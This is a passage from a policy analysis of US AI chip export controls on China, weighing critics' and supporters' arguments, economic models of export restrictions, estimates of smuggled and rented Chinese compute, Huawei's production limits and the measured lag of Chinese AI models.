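Chips and chipmaking equipment cost a great deal to develop and much less to produce once the design works. If a new etching machine costs $1 billion to develop and the world buys 1,000 of them, each buyer pays $1 million towards development. If China and the United States each develop their own machine and sell 500 each, every buyer pays $2 million, and the world has spent a second $1 billion developing a machine it already had. Reproducing an existing tool also takes up years that engineers could have spent inventing a better one.

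The loss from duplication is smaller if the second supplier competes with the first. Competition could push down prices in a market that one company dominates, as Nvidia does in AI chips. A second supplier could also keep factories running if a war or an earthquake stopped the first.

Triolo gives memory chips as an example. He says the controls stopped Samsung and SK Hynix from expanding their factories in China and slowed the Chinese producers YMTC and CXMT, just as AI data centres pushed demand for memory to record levels. Makers of computers and cars then had to compete for a smaller supply. The shortage may let American chipmakers do without Chinese customers, as McGuire argues, but it is bad for everyone who buys a phone.

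Other countries may have to choose between the two blocs or comply with the rules of both. In October 2025 China announced controls on foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, similar to the American foreign direct product rule, and then suspended their application abroad. Under such a system, a Japanese manufacturer could need permission from both Beijing and Washington for the same product. CSIS warns that the fear of a sudden cut-off gives other countries a reason to design American parts out of their products.

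In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that this distrust has spread from chips to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day the Chinese lab Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai could not have built the model overnight, so the order can explain only the timing and marketing of the release. The department later reversed its order, but Graylin and Rosenwasser think the damage to trust will last.

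China has also challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization, whose rules let members restrict trade to protect essential security interests. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, argue that this exception does not cover commercial or dual-use chips and AI models. If it did, governments could defend restricting almost any advanced product as a security measure.

Fragmentation could eventually reduce hostility, though. Lim and Ferguson point out that once China has its own supply chain, American export controls can no longer threaten it. The two countries would be poorer but would have less reason to fear each other's trade rules. Lim and Ferguson suggest that the two governments could limit the economic loss by agreeing to separate in only a few sensitive industries, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear arms in the 1970s, though such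 an agreement would be hard to enforce.

### Why the benefit might fade

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, bases its argument on the theory of "weaponized interdependence". A country at the centre of a trade network can use its position to coerce others, but each time it does so, it gives those countries more reason to leave the network. The group argues that Washington is therefore reducing its power over China by restricting chip exports.

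Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks the controls will leave the United States with a stronger competitor, even though they have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) writes that five years earlier Nvidia dominated China's AI chip market, and Chinese developers wrote their software for its CUDA platform. He says companies that could no longer count on American supplies turned to Huawei, which then had more customers, more money for research and less foreign competition.

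*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that chips alone give Washington less control than they once did. Developers can get more from the same hardware by improving their algorithms, and countries gain from using AI as well as from building the best model. But Chatham House wants to add controls, including limits on who can use powerful models through the cloud.

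Some Chinese experts are less dismissive of the controls than these Western critics. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". Another analyst, Ma Jihua, expected the halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to Chinese chips.

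Castro thinks Beijing is reluctant to buy the H200 because China learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers. But this reluctance also suggests that Beijing might have pushed its companies towards Chinese chips even if Washington had never restricted sales.

Supporters who expect AI to decide the contest within three or four years could accept most of Castro's argument and still favour the controls. But Triolo says some supporters now admit that a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear, and by then human-level AI may already have arrived. If he is right, expecting powerful AI soon is a reason to oppose the controls.

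### Who makes which complaint

| Critic | Main complaint | Preferred policy | Relevant interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Ministry of Commerce | Hostility and fragmentation | Withdraw the restrictions and consult | Government of the target country |
| Castro | Futility | Keep the US lead by selling American technology widely | ITIF's supporters include corporations |
| Chatham House | Futility | Several kinds of control, shared with allies | None declared |
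| Internet Governance Project | Futility | Compete in world markets | None declared |
| Triolo | All three | Narrower controls with regularly updated limits | Partner at a consultancy, where he leads work on China and technology |
| Graylin | All three | Controls only on military and mass-casualty threats; talks on AI safety | Spent 35 years building US companies' technology businesses in China |
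| Rendall and colleagues | Hostility | Joint safety research and no race | None declared |

Companies on both sides of the debate have commercial interests in it. The Internet Governance Project notes that Jensen Huang's opposition to the controls suits Nvidia. It also cites a Reuters report that the American memory maker Micron, which competes with Chinese producers, has pushed for the MATCH Act's tighter limits on chipmaking equipment.

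The complaints are also in tension. If the controls barely slow China, Beijing has less to fear from them, and the Taiwan scenario becomes much less plausible. The risk of a dangerous reaction grows if they slow China badly, but then the futility argument fails. A critic can still hold both views by arguing that Beijing reacts to what Washington is trying to do, whether or not it succeeds.

### What critics expect to happen

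If the controls provoke retaliation, Chinese countermeasures should follow new chip rules even when tariffs are stable. The critics disagree about the most important case so far, China's rare-earth licensing of April 2025. Triolo describes it as a response to the chip controls, while CSIS describes it as a reaction to the tariffs Trump had announced two days earlier. The November 2026 rule is a better test because the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against that rule specifically.

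Critics expect Chinese suppliers to take market share from foreign ones faster after 2022 than before, and faster in restricted products than in unrestricted ones. A steady rise across the whole chip industry would suggest that Beijing's older subsidies, not the controls, were the cause.

Critics also expect measurable income losses. The chip controls cover a small part of world trade, so income would fall by a large amount only if decoupling spread well beyond chips or Chinese retaliation stopped factories in other countries.

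Events of the past year count against the prediction that the two governments will have fewer channels for cooperation. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model frightened American officials into opening a dialogue with China on AI guardrails. A commentary from Fudan University credits the 2026 meeting between Xi and Trump with helping to bring AI into the two countries' strategic dialogue. The chip controls remained in force throughout. Critics of the controls can reply that the talks would have gone further without them, though nobody can check this directly. Their case would be clearer if Beijing suspended the AI talks and gave a chip rule as its reason.

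## The case for selling some chips and withholding the best

Some people who want the United States to win the AI race think it should sell China more chips, but not the best ones. Chinese companies could buy good American hardware about a generation old, while the newest would go to the United States and its partners. They argue that Chinese developers would then keep writing software for American chips, Huawei would have fewer customers, and American labs would still have better hardware. They agree with the hawks that the best chips matter for national security, and with the critics that a complete ban strengthens Chinese suppliers.

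### How older chips would keep China dependent

The argument depends on how hard it is for Chinese labs to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. A lab whose code runs on Nvidia's CUDA platform has to rewrite and retune much of it first. It will do that work if it has no access to Nvidia chips, but it has much less reason to while it can still buy them. Every lab that stays with Nvidia also deprives Huawei of revenue and of engineers who would find the faults in its software.

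Jensen Huang has made this case for years. On a 2025 earnings call, he said that American firms were in effect shut out of a $50 billion Chinese AI market, and that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition made them stronger abroad, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In his written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He also told lawmakers that national security required some boundaries on sales.

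Nvidia would make a great deal of money from this policy, but Daniel Bob, a former congressional adviser on trade, takes a related position from outside the company in RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China*. Bob would keep controls on advanced lithography, specific military uses and AI with direct battlefield relevance, and would end blanket bans on commercial sales. Read literally, that would let Nvidia sell even its newest chips to civilian buyers, which is more than Huang asks for. Bob argues that any control must slow China significantly while the United States uses the time to strengthen its own industry. He thinks current policy fails on both counts, partly because major American chip factories have been delayed until 2028 or later.

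Nvidia's data-centre chips have become about 2.6 times as fast every two years. A Chinese lab limited to chips one generation behind the best can make up the difference by installing about 2.6 times as many, if it can get them and pay for the extra electricity and networking. Withholding only the best chips therefore does little to hold back a rich buyer unless the US government also caps how many older chips that buyer can have, as the January 2026 rule did.

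But a cap undermines the other half of the plan, keeping Chinese developers on CUDA, because Nvidia has to meet most of their demand to do that. Chinese companies will try to buy whatever they want beyond the quota from Huawei, so a low quota gives Huawei many of the customers that the sales were meant to take away. Raising the quota to avoid this gives up much of the American advantage in compute.

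### Why the administration licensed the H200

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the administration's reasoning bluntly in July 2025, when it was about to let H20 sales resume. He said Washington would sell China Nvidia's fourth-best chip so that Chinese developers would become addicted to American technology. The H200 licences applied the same idea to a much stronger chip. Their conditions closely follow Huang's second principle, since American customers had to come first and receive more chips.

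The administration never fully agreed on selling China some chips and withholding the best. *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) describes two camps, one led by Lutnick and the other by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In this account, Bessent's camp wants to cut China off from advanced American technology. The H200 licences were a win for Lutnick's camp, but the remote access rule of November 2026, which Bessent's department helped to write, moved policy toward Bessent's position.

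Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who also favours tighter controls, told senators in June 2026 that restrictions on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead, ABC News reports. Tight limits on equipment fit well with selling chips, because if China cannot buy the machines to make good chips of its own, its developers will depend on American ones for longer. The combination still fails if Beijing will not let its companies buy American chips, and Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports meant that the policy got only a partial trial.

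By December the idea had powerful opponents in both parties. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, says that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting Nvidia's profits ahead of national security. The hearing was mainly about smuggling, which Huang also condemns, but Scott's demand would also stop licensed H200 sales.

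### How much depends on superintelligence

The most careful defence of the H200 decision from outside government and industry is *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a February commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank. It replies to Jake Sullivan, who had called the decision "nuts". Sullivan and Tal Feldman had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the right policy depends largely on whether AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off for a long time. If it accelerates, they argued, rivals will struggle to copy the result quickly, and the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

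The Brookings commentary accepts much of this reasoning but doubts that the conditions for a blockade hold. A blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were a few years away and only chips controlled by the United States could produce it, because delaying China by those few years could then give America a permanent advantage. But the commentary argues that scaling has "hit a wall", that leading models have become commodities which differ mainly in price and convenience, and that the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5, a model with comparable coding ability, entirely on Chinese chips. On that view, a delay achieves little, and strict controls give Chinese firms the high end of the world's largest chip market.

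Events later that year contradicted the commentary's claim that progress had stalled. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had hacking abilities, appeared two months after the commentary, and by the autumn AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

By Brookings' own logic, then, the main reason for loosening the controls has gone, but that does not make strict controls right. The commentary's case for a blockade also required that China could not reach superintelligence with its own chips, and fast progress in American labs is no evidence either way. GLM-5 is some evidence against it, though a good coding model is a long way from superintelligence. The delay would also have to last until the United States had turned its lead into something durable, which Triolo thinks could take a decade. Still, the results of 2026 give a government that thought superintelligence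 unlikely to come soon good reason to raise its estimate of the chance, and that alone increases the expected value of each month of delay.

### When a restriction on exports pays

Economists have tried to model when a country gains by restricting its own exports. In *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis working paper, Lam and Santacreu (2025) model companies that license technology to foreign firms in return for royalties. As two countries drift apart politically, a foreign licensee becomes more likely to break the contract. The owner raises its royalties to cover part of that risk but still licenses less. In the October 2025 version, a permanent increase in the political distance between the United States and China leaves Americans slightly better off on balance. A government in the model that cares only about what its people consume has no motive to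 add export controls.

If the government also values national security, which Lam and Santacreu measure as a technological lead over the rival, controls can be worth having even though they make the economy less efficient. If tighter controls also make Chinese retaliation more likely, the best policy is between free trade and a complete ban.

This result is the nearest thing to a formal proof of the middle position, but it does not settle whether the US should sell the H200, because almost every policy since 2022 has been somewhere between free trade and a complete ban. The model in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* also deals with licensed know-how, while a company that buys a chip gets computing power without learning how to make the chip. The paper's February 2026 revision kept the finding that a government concerned only with consumption has no reason to use controls, and added that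 fragmentation slows long-run growth. The abstract of the July 2026 revision no longer mentions export controls.

Deciding how much weight security deserves is harder. Quah (2025) argues in *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry* that security should not override every other goal. Governments that run industrial policies already trade off several goals against one another, and security is one more.

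Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, try to put numbers on the trade-off. They ask how heavily a country should tax exports that both armies and civilians use. A tax on chips makes them dearer for the Chinese military, which is the aim, but it also raises the price of Chinese electronics that contain those chips and that Americans buy. Simplified, the security part of the best tax is:

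Tax rate = (w × military share − returning share) ÷ e

Here w is the importance of winning a military contest relative to consumption at home, and e measures how easily the buyer can switch to another supplier. Alekseev and Lin estimate that, of each dollar of chips exported to China, roughly 20 cents goes to the military and roughly 10 cents returns to America in electronics. If w were 3 and e were 2, both invented numbers, the tax would be (3 × 0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 2, or 25 per cent. If Huawei's chips improved until e reached 5, the tax would fall to 10 per cent, because buyers would switch and the tax would do little to the Chinese military. If w were only 0.5, there would be no security reason for a tax.

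In this framework, a ban is a second-best tool for a government that would prefer a very high tax but can only allow or forbid a sale. The 25 per cent charge on the H200 looks more like the first-best tool, a tax, though nobody derived it from a formula like this. Alekseev and Lin also find that American export policy is much more powerful when the whole Western coalition takes part, and that reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade restrictions. They find that supporting defence production at home has about five times the effect of trade policy.

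The size of the existing gap also matters. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model two countries that divide their resources between producing goods and arming themselves. In their model, the leader has an incentive to block a technology transfer when the follower is far behind, when each country's output is poorly protected from the other, and when the follower is not very good at absorbing advanced technology. China absorbs technology very well, and even McGuire rates its researchers as at least America's equals. That weakens this argument for blocking transfers, at least for know-how.

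### What happens when the other side sees it coming

Alekseev and Lin take China's ability to switch suppliers as given, but in practice it depends on how Beijing expects Washington to behave. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), which studies this dependence, defines a dominant country's power over a customer as how much better off the customer is with access to that country's products than without it. A customer that expects threats will therefore invest in alternatives, even inferior ones, to make a cut-off less harmful.

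In the simplest version of the model, every foreign country cuts itself off completely and relies on its own small substitute. All of them end up worse off than they would be with neither coercion nor defences against it. The dominant country also loses, because it has nobody left to threaten. It does better if it can commit to using less of its power, for example through an international organisation, because other countries then keep buying from it.

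Clayton and colleagues apply this mainly to financial services, which they estimate are an important source of American power. They expect the logic to hold in other industries with large economies of scale, and chipmaking is one. This is good theoretical support for selling chips to China, but only if Beijing believes the sales will continue. After Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025, a Chinese buyer has little reason to rely on American promises. Lutnick probably weakened the case further with his remark about addiction, which gave Beijing a reason to refuse the chips.

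In the model, a dominant supplier's power also falls steeply as its market share starts to shrink. A country that loses a supplier of 95 per cent of some input has 5 units left out of every 100, while one that loses a supplier of 85 per cent has 15, three times as many. The first few Chinese alternatives therefore reduce American leverage the most. Selling H200s protects a lot of leverage if Huawei's market share is still marginal, but not much if it is already solid.

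China may also be pursuing independence whatever Washington does. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and opposes the controls, blames Washington for pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers. But he also notes that China started a $47 billion chip fund in May 2024 and has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips. These facts suggest that friendlier US policy would not have kept all Chinese firms as customers.

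Dependence can also restrain both sides. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, study decoupling through tariffs and find that it may reduce the concessions a country has to make to keep the peace. Decoupling can also make escalation more likely, because each side has less to lose from a conflict.

### A break-even example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what someone has to believe to support the controls. Suppose the controls cost the United States $30 billion a year, counting lost profits, weaker research and damage from retaliation, and each year of controls sets Chinese AI back by three months.

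Value a month of delay must have = yearly cost ÷ months of delay gained per year

$30 billion ÷ 3 = $10 billion

| Yearly cost | Months of delay gained per year | Each month must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 3 | $10 billion |
| $15 billion | 3 | $5 billion |
| $60 billion | 3 | $20 billion |
| $30 billion | 6 | $5 billion |
| $30 billion | 1 | $30 billion |
| $30 billion | 0 | No value is high enough |

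Doubling the cost doubles the break-even value, and doubling the delay halves it. The cost here is the loss to the country, so losing a $50 billion Chinese market would not cost it $50 billion. Nvidia would keep only part of that revenue as profit, and it can sell many of the same chips elsewhere.

The delay also has to last. If the controls added three months of delay a year for four years, and better Chinese chips then erased six of those twelve months, the United States would have paid $120 billion for a six-month delay, or $20 billion per month of delay.

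The Brookings argument depends on how much a month of delay is worth. Suppose it is worth $2 billion if superintelligence is far off and $100 billion if it is near. The expected value of a month then passes $10 billion once the chance that superintelligence is near exceeds about 8 per cent, so a government can think it is probably far off and still favour strict controls.

Military stakes point the same way. Alekseev and Lin infer from American defence spending that Washington behaves as if certain victory over China, compared with certain defeat, were worth 2.5 times yearly US output, or about $75 trillion. The figure is sensitive to their assumptions about weapons stockpiles. Taken at face value, it means a month of delay is worth $10 billion if it raises the American chance of winning by about one in 7,500. But if the controls also raised the yearly chance of a $10 trillion war by one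 in 1,000, they would add $10 billion a year in expected costs. That would raise the break-even value from $10 billion to about $13 billion, though nobody can measure changes in risk this small.

The middle position can be judged by comparing the last step of tightening with the earlier ones. Suppose a full ban costs $30 billion a year and causes a three-month delay, and selling older chips cuts the cost to $18 billion and the delay to two months. The milder policy is better than having no controls if a month of delay is worth more than $9 billion. A full ban costs another $12 billion for one more month. Selling some chips is therefore the best choice if a month is worth between $9 billion and $12 billion. Below that range the country should drop the controls, and above it the country should ban the sales.

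With some other numbers, the middle position is never best. If selling older chips saved only $5 billion a year and gave up two of the three months, keeping those two months through a ban would cost $2.5 billion each, while the one month kept under the milder policy would cost $25 billion. The middle position can be best only if the last step of tightening is unusually expensive, for instance because it provokes retaliation or pushes Chinese developers off CUDA for good.

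The H200 licences conceded a lot in exchange for the sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the licences closed most of the performance gap between the chips Washington withheld and those it allowed. In a chip shortage, the licences also preserve fewer sales, because other buyers will take the chips that China does not buy.

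## Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

The controls have left Chinese developers with much less compute than their American rivals, and almost certainly less than they would otherwise have bought. The effect on Chinese models is smaller and harder to measure. In most tests during 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones, but nobody has shown how much of that lag the controls caused.

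To slow Chinese AI, a rule has to reduce the number of chips that Chinese companies obtain. That reduction then has to affect their total compute, then their models, and finally how people use those models, with some of the effect lost at every step.

### How many chips got through

The research group Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip on 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China, including chips that China made itself, and 72 per cent is in the United States. In a separate count, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. Smuggled chips probably explain much of the difference between the two figures for China.

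All such totals are uncertain. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data on computing clusters, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses little about its data centres.

| Source of Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, to end of 2025 | About 1.2 million | Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed chips |
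| Smuggled chips, to end of 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Prosecutors have broken up several large operations |
| Chips rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million | Large data centres need a licence |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Short of memory |

Legal sales of weaker chips were a large gap in the controls until 2025. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington stopped the sales that April, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). These were around 1.5 million chips. Their combined arithmetic speed equaled that of only 220,000 H100s, but they had as much memory bandwidth as about 1.2 million H200s, so they were mainly useful for running models.

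Licensed H200s would have been far more useful for training, but Beijing's import restrictions kept sales low. Selling H200s to China can also reduce the computing power available to American customers. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that if the supply of high-bandwidth memory is fixed, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of the faster B200s. American customers would then lose 1.7 units of processing performance for each unit China gained.

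Epoch AI used two methods to estimate chip smuggling into China. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total would be about 375,000 if investigators had detected 80 per cent of the trade and 3 million if they had detected 10 per cent, before any discount for false allegations or for chips that never reached China. The second method estimated the number of sellers inside China and how much each one sold. Combining the two gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China and roughly as much as the American lab xAI had at the time.

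Trade records give this some support. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The evidence from Nanos and colleagues implies around a million chips, about twice Epoch's count for the end of 2025. The total may have grown since then.

Remote access could give China more compute than smuggling does, but the evidence is much weaker. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. China's own stock was about 2 million at the end of 2025, so rented chips might have added anywhere from a third of that amount to more than four times it. Cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs to require them to identify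 their customers, because it cannot otherwise know how China uses the compute.

The New York Times found one case of renting in which a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). After Washington issued its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, Asian operators began to sound out American clients to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November. The drop is consistent with large Chinese customers leaving the market, though it could have other causes.

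### What China can make for itself

An executive at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so their combined compute comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

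That is very close to what McGuire forecast in 2025, though he underestimated how many chips Huawei could make. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, he called it a "very aggressive" assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. Huawei reached that number, but partly by using foreign components it had stockpiled or smuggled.

The most important stockpile was memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. About 240,000 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and most of the rest depend on the stockpile or on smuggling. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and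 colleagues, 2025) had identified memory as the bottleneck a year earlier.

The shortage of memory should ease as CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands. But Huawei would still have to rely on SMIC, which cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. SMIC can pack transistors more tightly by printing each layer in several passes, but that slows production and raises costs.

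Manufacturing defects make large chips especially expensive. In a simple model, the share of working chips falls exponentially with their area:

Yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

SMIC does not publish its defect rate. If the rate were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure made up for illustration, 26 per cent of chips with an area of 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45 per cent of chips of 400 square millimetres. Huawei's 2025 flagship contains two pieces of silicon of roughly the larger size, and its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, contains two of roughly the smaller size. Epoch thinks Huawei probably made the newer pieces smaller to get more working chips from each wafer.

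The better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch assumes it costs around $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a given arithmetic speed costs about 3.4 times as much on Huawei's chip as on the B300, while memory bandwidth costs about the same.

Epoch expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, worth over $40 billion, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch assumes that Nvidia keeps to its schedule and that China cannot build advanced lithography machines before 2030.

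The difference in computing capacity is already visible in individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has computing capacity equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

### How much delay a shortage should cause

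Less compute does not translate directly into worse models, because algorithms keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer needs only a sixth as much compute to train a model of the same ability a year later. A developer with less compute can therefore match its rival's present models by waiting:

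Lag in years = ln(rival's compute ÷ developer's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in efficiency)

For a developer with one-fifth of its rival's compute, the lag is ln 5 ÷ ln 6 = 1.61 ÷ 1.79 = 0.90 years, or about 11 months. The rival improves in the meantime, so the developer stays about 11 months behind.

The calculation assumes that ability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, and that the weaker developer's compute does not grow while it catches up. It also assumes that both developers use the same share of their compute for training, and that the weaker one learns of new methods as soon as its rival does and gains as much from them.

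The result is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year.

| Rival's compute advantage | Lag if efficiency grows sixfold a year | Lag if efficiency doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
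| 2 times | 5 months | 8 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 19 months |
| 7 times | 13 months | 22 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 27 months |
| 25 times | 22 months | 37 months |

Each doubling of the rival's compute advantage adds the same amount to the lag, about five months at the faster rate. So if American compute keeps growing faster than Chinese compute, as McGuire expects, the lag should lengthen steadily.

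The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. By this formula, Chinese models should be at least 13 months behind, but the measured gap is about half that. One reason is that national totals exaggerate the difference between individual labs, because American compute is divided among several competing labs and many other customers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates of training compute have usually been too high.

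*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the main training run for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from the Beijing lab Moonshot, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so Cunningham used a figure from another Chinese model. If the estimate is right, an American run of 10²⁶ operations would be only about four times as large, which corresponds to a lag of just under ten months.

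Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, a chip shortage may harm a lab's experiments more than its final training run. Cunningham estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. A lab with few chips can copy published methods but has to find unpublished ones itself, which the formula doesn't account for.

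### How far behind the best Chinese models are

American labs have led Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on the index, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, got similar results from its own tests. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In computer security, the gap was four months.

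A difference of a month or two between such figures means little, because labs release models at irregular intervals and a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains that the gap can be measured from the release date of the American model just above, from that of the one just below, or from a smooth curve fitted to all the American models. The first two methods are biased in opposite directions, and scaling01 prefers the curve.

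Other sources conclude that the gap has almost gone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that it "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026), citing the same index, reports that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts measured a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 per cent by October.

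Chinese models can be six months behind American ones and still score within 3 percentage points of them, because the gap between scores shrinks when a test is too easy. Suppose an American model solves 95 per cent of the problems on an easy test and a Chinese model solves 92 per cent. Their odds of success are 19 to 1 and 11.5 to 1, so the American model's odds are 1.65 times as good. If that ratio held on a harder test where the American model solved half the problems, the Chinese model would solve 38 per cent, a gap of 12 points.

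CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 follow this pattern. Its overall index compares odds in the same way, to avoid the problem.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Fixing bugs in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Moving software to another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
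| Turning software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

PortBench is also private, so developers cannot train their models on its questions. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 was about as good at coding as much newer American models, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse on this test than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February.

A lag measured in months can stay constant while China's disadvantage grows. When American progress speeds up, a Chinese model that is still six months behind is further behind in ability.

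### What the DeepSeek and Kimi models show

DeepSeek's V3 model, from late 2024, became famous for costing less than $6 million to train. Allen, the CSIS analyst, explained the figure in testimony to Congress. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time, which at $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million. That covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. V3 is good evidence that a skilled lab can do a great deal with Nvidia chips modified to fit the 2022 rule, but it does not show how well DeepSeek would have done with only Chinese chips.

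DeepSeek has since tried Chinese chips, with mixed results. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei hardware but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It optimised V4 for Huawei's chips and used them for some of the training, but Cunningham finds no evidence that it used them for the first and most demanding stage.

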